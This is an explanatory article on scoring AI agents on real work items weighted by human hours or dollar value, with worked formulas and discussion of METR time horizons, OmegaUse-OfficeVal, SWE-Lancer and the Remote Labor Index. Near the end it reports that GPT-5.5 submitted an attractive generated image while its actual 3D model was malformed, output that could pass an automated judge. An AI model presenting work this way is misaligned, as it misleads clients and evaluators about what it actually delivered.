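# Weighting Real Work Items by Engineer Time or Economic Value in AI Evaluations

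## What does it mean to weight work items?

Some evaluations of AI systems use real work instead of exam questions. A work item is one unit of that work with a defined outcome, such as a ticket in a team's issue tracker, a change to a codebase, or a project that a client once posted for freelancers. An agent, which is an AI model with tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, attempts each item. A grader (a set of automatic tests, a human expert, or sometimes another model) then decides whether the outcome is good enough. When the evaluator adds up the passes and failures, every item can count the same, or each can count in proportion to a weight, such as the hours a person spent on it or the money it was worth.

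Much of the interest in such evaluations comes from people who want to know how much of the work of building AI could be done by AI agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking this, puts performance on research and engineering tasks first among its metrics and notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends also using figures from developers' own work, since a public benchmark may miss how capable a model is inside the codebase it can access. It lists how software tasks are "counted and weighted" among the problems that still need work.

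### One formula, several scores

The scores all come out of the same formula. Give each item a weight w and a result r, where r is 1 if the agent completed the item and 0 if it did not. (Some graders award part marks, and then r lies in between.) The score is the sum of weight times result, divided by the sum of the weights:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the unweighted score, which is the share of items the agent completed. If the weights are human hours, it gives the time-weighted score, which is the completed items' share of the total hours. If the weights are money values, it gives the value-weighted score. Because the formula divides by the total weight, only the ratios between weights matter, so switching from hours to minutes or from dollars to yuan doesn't change the score.

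Suppose an engineering team closes five tickets in a week, and an agent later attempts the same five.

| Ticket | Hours a person spent | Worth to the team | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mend a broken dashboard link | 1 | $200 | completes it |
| B: correct a setting that leaves rented servers idling | 1 | $5,000 | completes it |
| C: add an export button | 2 | $300 | completes it |
| D: write missing tests | 4 | $500 | completes it |
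| E: move a data pipeline to new storage | 32 | $4,000 | fails |

The agent completes four items out of five, so its unweighted score is 80%. Those four account for 8 of the 40 engineer hours, which makes the time-weighted score 20%. They were worth $6,000 out of $10,000, so the value-weighted score is 60%.

Each of these scores measures something different, and none is the single correct one. Someone who runs the ticket queue would care about the 80%, which is the share of requests the team could hand over. A manager planning next year's headcount would care about the 20%, which is the share of labour those requests held, though it overstates the saving if somebody has to check the agent's work. The 60% is the share of total value that the completed requests carried. Most of it comes from ticket B, and if the agent had failed B as well, its value-weighted score would have been 10%.

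A second agent that fails the four small tickets but completes E would score 20% by count, 80% by hours and 40% by value. Whether it is better than the first agent depends on the weights.

Weighting also changes rankings in real data, though less dramatically. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 100 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and slides. They recorded how long each task took junior workers without AI help, along with an estimate of its market price. GLM-5.2 had the best unweighted score, 17.91 out of 100, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus at 17.51. When tasks were weighted by hours, Qwen3.7-Plus came first and GLM-5.2 dropped to fourth, behind MiniMax M3, which had been last in the unweighted ranking. When they were weighted by price, Qwen3.7-Plus again came first and GLM-5.2 was third.

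Zhou and colleagues do not divide their weighted scores by the benchmark's total weight, so the time-weighted 34.73 they report for Qwen3.7-Plus is in hours. The whole benchmark totals about 232 hours, so by the formula above Qwen3.7-Plus scores roughly 15% and GLM-5.2 roughly 13%. Weighted by price, they score about 16% and 14%. These gaps are small for 100 tasks, and another 100 tasks might well produce a different order.

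Counting every item once is also a weighting, and sometimes a strange one. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, studied how its own staff used its coding agent and found that 8.6% of the tasks involved "papercuts", minor fixes that people say they would normally put off. An unweighted score counts each of these as much as ticket E.

A subtler problem with hour weights is that they depend on which items are in the set. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) distinguishes how long a task takes each time from its share of a worker's time, which also depends on how often the task recurs. Suppose 1-hour tickets like A arrive 40 times a month and 32-hour tickets like E arrive once. In an evaluation with one ticket of each kind, the small ticket gets 1 hour of weight out of 33, about 3%. Over the month, though, small tickets take 40 hours out of 72, or 56%. Sampling at random from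 everything a team did gets the frequencies roughly right, but hour weights can't correct them in a benchmark that collects one good example of each kind of work.

Evaluations can also use human time without weighting by it. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* contrasts weights with measures that use time as an axis, such as the time horizon, which is the human task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. OpenAI likewise sorts its researchers' tasks into bands by estimated human effort. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026. Combining those rates into one score would require the number of tasks in each band and a decision about how much each task should count.

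### Hours, cost, price and benefit

The "worth" column in the table above can mean several things. An engineer spent one hour on ticket B, the server setting. If an hour of that engineer's time costs the employer $100 in salary and overheads, the labor cost was $100. A freelancer might have charged $150 for the same fix, which would be the price. The benefit to the buyer is the $5,000 that the team no longer wastes on idle servers. Time, cost, price and benefit are all reasonable weights, and people call at least three of them "value".

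Weighting by cost is similar to weighting by hours, but the results can differ when hourly rates vary. If everyone on the team costs $100 an hour, the rate cancels out and the agent still scores 20%. If a senior engineer at $200 an hour did the four small tickets and a contractor at $50 an hour did E, both halves of the work would cost $1,600. The agent would then score 50%, although the hours and its performance are unchanged. Some of the dollar values in benchmarks are labor costs of this kind. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, bases its values on completion times and wage statistics. Tasks in its smaller "gold" subset have an average value of about $398 and an average length of 9.5 hours.

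Two parties have to agree on a price, so in a voluntary deal it normally lies between what the work costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer. A payout, the sum a client paid a freelancer for an item, therefore shows that the client expected at least that much benefit, but not how much more. For the $5,000 server fix, a $150 payout would give a correct minimum but be nearly useless as a measure of the benefit.

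Prices seem to follow hours more closely within a market than across markets. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, mostly multimedia work, that took 29 hours and cost the client $600 on average. The freelancers' self-reported hours correlate well with their earnings, as one would expect if clients there mostly pay for labour. But the correlation is loose enough that single projects can differ widely. Among the ten public ones, the most expensive took 22 hours, while a cheaper one took 60. Hours are a worse guide to price across professions. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average 29-hour project.

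The office tasks of Zhou and colleagues work out to about $3 per hour of human work, against roughly $21 for the freelance projects, so pooling dollar weights from the two would be a mistake. The $3 figure also combines two kinds of price. For about a fifth of the tasks, practitioners supplied a price from similar work they had outsourced, which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign of perceived importance or willingness to pay. For the rest, three experts estimated a price from the occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay. An estimate based on typical pay is much closer to a cost than to a benefit, so the weights don't measure the same thing for every task.

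Researchers can also price a task by comparing it with other jobs. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, estimated the typical task's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and found that this value rose about 25% over seven months. These estimates reflect the open-market price of similar work, and the result could be worth far more than that, or nothing, to the person who asked for it.

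People who ask about economic value usually mean benefit, which is the hardest of the four to observe. Often the buyer doesn't know it either. Benefit still matters in practice because it affects who should do a task. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on freelance work, separates the value of a successful outcome from the cost of achieving it, and compares an agent alone, an agent with human feedback, and a human alone. In its model, the agent alone is the best choice for low-value tasks. As the value rises, the extra reliability of human involvement becomes worth paying for, and a human should do the whole job for the highest-value tasks, because a failure would cost more than automation saves. Hours alone can't determine that choice, since a one-hour ticket may have a low or high value.

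Another difficulty with weighting by benefit is that adding up weights assumes each item's worth doesn't depend on what happens to the others. That holds for hours but often not for benefits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both results. If an evaluator had split those projects into tickets and weighted them by hours, the agents would presumably have scored well on the engineering, even though most of its worth depended on answering the questions. Weighting by benefit instead would require assigning the value of the answers to particular tickets, and the formula provides no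 way to do that.

### Why the public evidence comes from other kinds of work

Work at a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable models, includes deciding what to research, designing experiments, writing code, building datasets, monitoring training runs, analysing the results and explaining them to colleagues. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Tickets from this work can reveal unreleased methods and weak points in a lab's systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of research inside a lab, but it cites security and proprietary information as limits on what the company will disclose.

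The data that labs do publish is hard to reweight. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that labs disclose such data voluntarily and sporadically, each by its own metrics. Anthropic has gone further than most. To measure how far AI carries out its research and development, it drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It then had Claude study how people and AI shared the work, with a separate Claude model as judge. But the published results are aggregate shares, such as the 26% of the work that Claude "leads", and nobody outside Anthropic can convert that figure into a share of hours or value. Readers can do this for the five tickets above because the table has a row for each ticket.

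Freelance and office work is easier to study. A client who hires a stranger has to write a brief and agree on a payment, and researchers can often get hold of both. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, uses such payments. For other benchmarks, researchers pay professionals to do office tasks and record how long they take. But this approach selects for work that someone could describe fully in writing and hand over. In the benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent gets one fixed prompt, produces one set of outputs, and can't ask what the client meant, whereas an engineer at a lab can ask about a vague ticket.

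## Why does weighting by human hours lower an agent's score?

Among the five tickets, counting hours cut the agent's score from 80% to 20%, because the one ticket it failed held 32 of the 40 hours. The same happens to any agent that fails mostly on the longer items. An exact version of this holds for every kind of work:

time-weighted score − unweighted score = covariance of hours and results ÷ mean hours per item

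The covariance of hours and result is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the five tickets, that is 1.6 − 8 × 0.8 = −4.8. Dividing by the mean of 8 hours gives −0.6, the 60-point drop. If the agent had failed mostly on short tickets, the covariance would have been positive and weighting by hours would have raised its score.

Weighting by human hours lowers an agent's score only if the agent does worse on work that takes people longer. Agents generally do on software tasks, and the best-known evidence for this is the time horizon.

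### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the horizon on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

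METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With L for the human time, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ h)ᵏ)

The number k sets how steeply the chance of success falls with the logarithm of task length. The number h is the 50% time horizon, the task length L at which the chance of success is one half. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

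An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This variation doesn't affect the overall score, because the sum uses only the average success rate at each task length.

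The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses.

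Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates for newer models rest partly on extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a general capability index to estimate the 80% time horizon that METR's method would give for the best models of September 2026, and gets 26.7 hours.

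Time horizons use human time to place tasks on a curve, not to weight them, so a success on an eight-hour task doesn't earn eight times the credit of a success on a one-hour task. Turning a horizon into a score also requires knowing how many tasks of each length a team has. An agent with a four-hour horizon might complete nearly all of a queue of ten-minute tickets and almost none of a list of month-long projects.

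### From a success curve to a time-weighted score

We assume that task lengths are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, the log-spread. This assumption is convenient for work with many short tasks and a few very long ones. If the median is one hour (m = 0) and s = 1.5, about two thirds of the tasks take between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours.

Weighting by hours multiplies the height of the bell curve at each log-length x by the length itself, eˣ. The exponent of the curve becomes

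x − (x − m)² ÷ 2s² = −(x − m − s²)² ÷ 2s² + a constant

Weighting by hours produces another bell curve with the same spread but moves its centre from m to m + s². Here the new centre is 2.25, which corresponds to e^2.25, or about 9.5 hours. So although the median task takes an hour, tasks longer than 9.5 hours account for half of the total hours.

For the agent, replace the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape and makes the averages easy to work out. Its log-spread, t, measures how gradually success falls as tasks get longer. Success on a task then amounts to the task's log-length plus a random error of spread t staying below ln h. The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and their variances add. This gives

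unweighted score = Φ((ln h − m) ÷ √(s² + t²))

time-weighted score = Φ((ln h − m − s²) ÷ √(s² + t²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

For a horizon of four hours and t = 1, the square root is 1.80. The unweighted score is Φ(1.39 ÷ 1.80), so the agent completes about 78% of the items. The time-weighted score is Φ((1.39 − 2.25) ÷ 1.80), so those items account for about 32% of the total human hours.

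The same calculation for other horizons:

| Horizon | Items completed | Hours completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 78% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 61% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 86% |

Going from 16 to 64 hours adds about 5 points to the unweighted score and about 24 to the time-weighted one. That could be an argument for hour weights, since they can still separate strong agents when the unweighted score is nearly at its ceiling. But those gains depend on success rates that are hard to measure. In this example, tasks longer than 16 hours make up 3% of the items but 36% of the hours, and METR's warning begins at 16 hours.

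The size of the drop depends heavily on how much the tasks vary in length. With s = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the agent would complete 89% of the items, which account for 85% of the hours. Hour weights therefore have little effect on a benchmark whose tasks are similar in length, even when agents do clearly worse on longer tasks.

It also depends on t, and t = 1 is probably too steep for work inside a lab. OpenAI's success rates were 46% on work of two to four hours and 35% on work of four to eight. Placing each rate at the middle of its band on a log scale and fitting a normal curve through both gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours and a t of about 2.4. Two points are too few to establish the curve, but it puts the 80% horizon at 17 minutes, and Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, so it may be roughly right.

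With the same lognormal mix of tasks, an agent with this flatter curve would complete 61% of the items and 31% of the hours. Its horizon is only about half as long as that of the agent in the worked example, but their time-weighted scores are nearly the same. This is because it completes more of the very long tasks, although it fails more of the short ones. A longer horizon therefore doesn't guarantee a higher time-weighted score.

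Errors in the human times affect the time-weighted score less than one might expect, as long as all the times come from the same source. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But if every task's time is too long by the same factor, the horizon grows by that factor too and each task keeps its share of the hours, so the time-weighted score doesn't change.

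A time-weighted score becomes unreliable when it combines METR's horizon with the hours from a team's own tickets. In the worked example, a 2.3-fold mismatch would put the score anywhere from 17% to 49%. The mismatch could easily be larger, partly because METR's testers lack the context that a team's own engineers have. Naam estimates that METR-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios are rough because the METR-based horizons come from the capability index, not direct tests. But Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original suite. A team that wants a time-weighted score for its own work should fit the curve to its own items or run the agent on them.

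### A test on 100 office tasks

OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the office benchmark that reversed the order of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, gives both hours and a price for every task, so it can be used to check the derivation.

To measure the hours, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 annotators and gave each task to at least two of them. A senior expert checked every deliverable. Annotators had to revise any that fell short, and the revision time counted. When the slower of the two took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, a third person also did the task. The recorded time is the mean of the two shortest valid times. Annotators also had an incentive to work quickly, because the best-ranked quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter earned 1.25 times, provided that their work passed.

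This rule produces shorter times than METR's would. If three people took 2, 3 and 6 hours, the weight would be 2.5 hours, while the geometric mean is 3.3 and the ordinary mean is 3.7. The slowest time is dropped only when a third person took part, so the rule reduces the weights of the tasks on which people differed most and leaves the others unchanged.

When three experts priced a task, Zhou and colleagues discarded the highest or lowest estimate if it was at least twice as far from the middle estimate as the other was. For example, with estimates of $4, $5 and $9, they would discard the $9 and price the task at $4.50.

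The agents can earn part marks. A file that fails any basic usability check scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of available points that the agent earned, after deductions for damage to the file. The benchmark totals 232.4 hours and $685.60, and dividing the published weighted scores by those totals gives:

| | Unweighted | By hours | By price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8% | 23.4% (54.45 h) | 21.1% ($144.61) |
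| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% (30.13 h) | 13.6% ($93.51) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% (34.73 h) | 15.5% ($106.50) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% (31.29 h) | 14.0% ($95.96) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% (27.14 h) | 11.6% ($79.33) |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% (30.81 h) | 11.2% ($76.97) |

Weighting by hours lowers every score in the table, as expected. The median task took 2.03 hours and the mean was 2.32. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of mean to median depends only on the log-spread, so these figures imply a log-spread of about 0.5. By the derivation, weighting by hours then moves the median only from 2.0 to about 2.7 hours, which is why the drops are much smaller than in the worked example.

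Treating the part marks as success rates allows a rough check of both curves. Starting from the five unweighted scores, the steep curve with t = 1 predicts time-weighted scores of 9% to 12%, too low for all five models. The flatter curve from OpenAI's tasks predicts 12% to 15%, the same range as the actual scores. However, its predictions for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 are each off by about two points, in opposite directions, so a single curve doesn't fit every model.

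The ranking reverses because weighting by hours lowers some models' scores more than others. GLM-5.2 loses more than a quarter of its score, Qwen3.7-Plus about 15%, and MiniMax M3 only 4%. One possible reason is that GLM-5.2 scored above 50 on 14% of the tasks, the most of any model, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored zero on the fewest. But that is a guess, and the gap may be due to chance.

People also score lower on the longer tasks, so part of each model's drop may come from the tasks and how they are marked. Longer tasks offer more chances to break something that a usability check would catch. When hours are the weights, GLM-5.2 falls from 64% of the human score to 55%, but Qwen3.7-Plus stays at about 63%. Zhou and colleagues describe the decline with length as particularly pronounced for the models. These totals support that description for GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not for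 the other two models.

Human hours are also an odd unit of completed work. The annotators kept revising their files until an expert accepted them, yet the automatic marking gave even the best submissions 27.8% on average, and zero on 29% of the tasks. By this measure, the people who supplied the 232 hours completed 54 hours of work. The 34.73 hours for Qwen3.7-Plus is therefore best treated as a weighted mark and should not be reported as 35 hours of labour saved.

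Weighting by price gives similar results, which is a little surprising because prices vary more than hours do. The median price is $5.11 and the mean is $6.86, which implies a log-spread of nearly 0.8 if prices are lognormal. If price followed difficulty as closely as hours do, weighting by it should lower the scores further, but for three of the five models it lowers them slightly less. Price is probably a weaker indicator than time of how hard these tasks are for an agent.

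GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, shows the same tendency in models' win rate against human professionals, which falls as tasks get longer. A win rate compares an agent's work with a person's on the same task, so tasks that are hard for everyone shouldn't lower it. The decline is therefore better evidence that agents do worse relative to people on longer tasks.

### When longer work isn't harder

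Even a weak link between human time and failure can lower an hour-weighted score substantially when task lengths vary widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other benchmarks but left some out of its main analysis because human time predicted success too poorly. It excluded a benchmark if doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. In the worked example, an agent whose odds of failure grew by exactly 1.28 times with each doubling would still score about 61% by items but 43% by hours.

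Over some ranges of length, longer tasks may be hardly any harder for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. An agent should therefore get about the same score with or without hour weights on a support queue where every ticket takes a human 2 to 30 minutes.

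Hours are an even poorer guide to difficulty when the work is repetitive. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could split the work. What it calls a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Ticket trackers don't make this distinction, so an engineer who updates a setting by hand in 200 files may log ten hours on one ticket.

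An agent's score on that ticket depends on whether the grader gives partial credit. Suppose the agent gets each file right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. With partial credit, it scores 99% on average, however many files there are. If the ticket passes only when all 200 files are right, the agent's chance of passing is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An agent that writes one script for the whole job will probably get every file right or every file wrong, so the number of files hardly affects its score.

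Weighting by hours can raise a score when some of the work takes people a long time without being especially difficult. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a check took a person eight hours and a coding task took two, an evaluation with one of each would have an expected score of 52% unweighted and 68% weighted by hours. Those lengths are invented, but a lab whose engineers watch training runs overnight could plausibly have a similar mix.

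The opposite case, short work that agents do badly, may be more important for research. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which may take a person only minutes. If a researcher spends 20 minutes deciding which experiment to run and an engineer then spends 40 hours building it, the decision gets less than 1% of the weight, so an agent that always chose a bad experiment but built it well would score above 99%.

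## What do freelance payouts measure?

Weighting by money could give that 20-minute decision the credit it doesn't get when items are weighted by hours, but only if someone had paid for it separately and paid what it was worth. Freelance clients pay separately for single pieces of work, and two benchmarks use these payments as weights: SWE-Lancer, which covers software jobs, and the Remote Labor Index, which covers a much wider range of digital projects.

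### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in 2025. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), a later paper that builds on it, the benchmark has over 1,400 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. The payouts range from $50 for a small fix to $32,000 for a new feature and average about $700. In a value-weighted score, the $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes.

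Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent implementation, has 463 tasks, all jobs for one client, the software company Expensify. In the 198 coding tasks, the agent must write the fix or feature. In the 265 managerial tasks, it must choose the right proposal for a job from several. The implementation reports the share of tasks passed and a "money total", which is the sum of the passed tasks' prices.

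An agent therefore gets the full price of a managerial task for choosing the right proposal. That seems generous, because the price is presumably what Expensify paid for the finished work, and choosing a proposal is only one step towards it. An agent can also earn money on these tasks by guessing. If each one had four proposals, an agent that picked at random would earn a quarter of the managerial money on average, while random code would earn nothing on the coding tasks.

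Scores differ widely between the two kinds of task. Inspect Evals lists GPT-4o's original results as 8.0% on the coding tasks and 37.0% on the managerial ones. The pooled score is about 25%, and roughly six out of seven successes are on managerial tasks. A money total that combines the two is a poor measure of how much software the agent could write.

The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. The default is one per task, but a tester can allow more and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent that guessed at random five times among four proposals would be right at least once on 76% of tasks. A real client would have to work out which of the five answers to trust.

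The data include one price per task and no history of offers or bids, so they can't show whether Expensify set the price, negotiated it, or raised it after nobody took an earlier offer. Prices from one buyer should be easier to compare than prices from hundreds of clients with different budgets. Inspect Evals lists scores only for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so SWE-Lancer is more useful as an example of payout weighting than as evidence about current agents.

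### The Remote Labor Index

The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Its 240 projects include animations, 3D models, floor plans, logos, music and interactive charts.

To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) posted jobs on Upwork in 43 categories and hired 358 freelancers to supply samples of past work. For each sample, the freelancer handed over the brief, the input files and the finished product, and received between $15 and $200, or $41 on average. The project's dollar value in the benchmark is what the freelancer reported earning from the original job, not this fee. A smaller number of projects came from other sources, mainly work the team found online whose creators agreed to supply a time and a price.

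The dollar values are rough figures that freelancers reported, often in round numbers, without confirmation from the clients. When a freelancer gave a range, the team used the midpoint. Some of the values are a freelancer's estimate of a fair price for recreating the work from scratch, and the published totals don't separate these estimates from real payments. About 5% of the projects have no price and 16% have no completion time.

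By a rough comparison, the RLI's projects are about as long as the freelancers' usual jobs but cost 2.4 times as much. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364, or about 26 hours and $262 per job. The RLI's projects average 29 hours and $633.

This could have innocent explanations. Freelancers may have offered their best-paid work, their rates may have risen with experience, and the "fair price" estimates may have been generous. Value-weighted scores wouldn't change if every price were too high by the same factor, but if only the estimates are too high, projects with estimated prices get too much weight.

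### Projects completed and dollars earned

Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes, so it is an unweighted score.

"Dollars earned" is the sum of the freelancers' prices for the projects that the agent completed. An almost acceptable version adds nothing to the sum. Dividing the sum by its maximum, $143,991, gives a value-weighted score. No client paid the agents, so the measure assumes that an acceptable version from an agent would sell for the freelancer's full price.

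The two measures compare as follows for the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested in October 2025. The project counts are the published rates multiplied by 240.

| Model | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of dollars | Average per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
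| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Every model's share of the dollars is less than half its share of the projects. The table is weak evidence that agents fail more often on expensive work, though. The median project cost $200, and a few very large payouts, up to $22,500, raise the average to three times that. An agent with a handful of successes would probably miss those payouts even if price had no effect on its chance of success.

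Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $322 less. One more completed project of ordinary size could put Grok 4 ahead in dollars. The table gives GPT-5's results with a command line. With a graphical desktop instead, GPT-5 completed only two projects but earned $858, the same amount Grok 4 earned from five.

### Scores since October 2025

By July 2026, the best agents were completing enough projects to make the comparison more meaningful. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better test conditions may explain some of the rise. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize their drafts. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests.

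Other reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both figures correspond to 35 successes (35 ÷ 218 and 35 ÷ 240). Anthropic later restored access, and 38 ÷ 240 is 15.8%, so the 15.8% figure probably includes the remaining 22 projects, with three more successes among them. The small revision isn't surprising, since the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

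The rates have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, which came out in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

None of these newer results includes a dollar total. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines dollars earned as one of its four main metrics but ranks the models by automation rate alone. Outsiders can't calculate the totals because 230 of the 240 projects are private.

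In principle, the missing totals could vary widely. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly lognormal, and a mean of $633 with a median of $200 implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the natural log of price. The 41.3% of projects that Fable 5.2 completed would then account for about 4% of the money if they were the cheapest and about 90% if they were the most expensive.

The real share is probably much closer to 41%. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long a person had taken to complete them, the success rates of the models tested in July were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

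This is quite different from the pattern on METR's software tasks, so weighting by hours should leave RLI scores about the same or raise them a little. Since hours and prices correlate at 0.785, weighting by price may not lower the recent scores much either, though a few expensive failures could still lower them.

For recent models, the choice of judge may matter more than the choice of weight. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of the projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while human evaluators passed them on 6.25% and 8.33%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. If a judge missed this, its dollar total would include payouts that no client would make.

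### How a freelance price forms

The price falls somewhere between the freelancer's minimum and the client's maximum, and where it falls depends on things that have little to do with how much the client benefits.

Ticket B from the first section, the server fix, was worth $5,000 to the team. Suppose three freelancers are available and would do the job for at least $150, $180 and $400. If they bid against each other, the first can win at just under $180. If the first two are busy that week, the price will be at least $400, and the exact amount will depend on how well each side bargains. The benefit to the team is $5,000 in both cases. An urgent deadline also raises the price, because fewer freelancers are free at short notice.

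Payouts for identical work can differ several-fold just because freelancers have different alternatives and face different risks. The least a freelancer will accept depends largely on what else they could earn, which varies with location. For a three-hour job, someone who could otherwise earn $10 an hour needs at least $30, while someone who could earn $60 an hour needs at least $180. A freelancer who expects one client in ten not to pay has to charge $167 to receive $150 on average. If the price is fixed, the freelancer may also charge extra for the risk that the job takes longer than expected.

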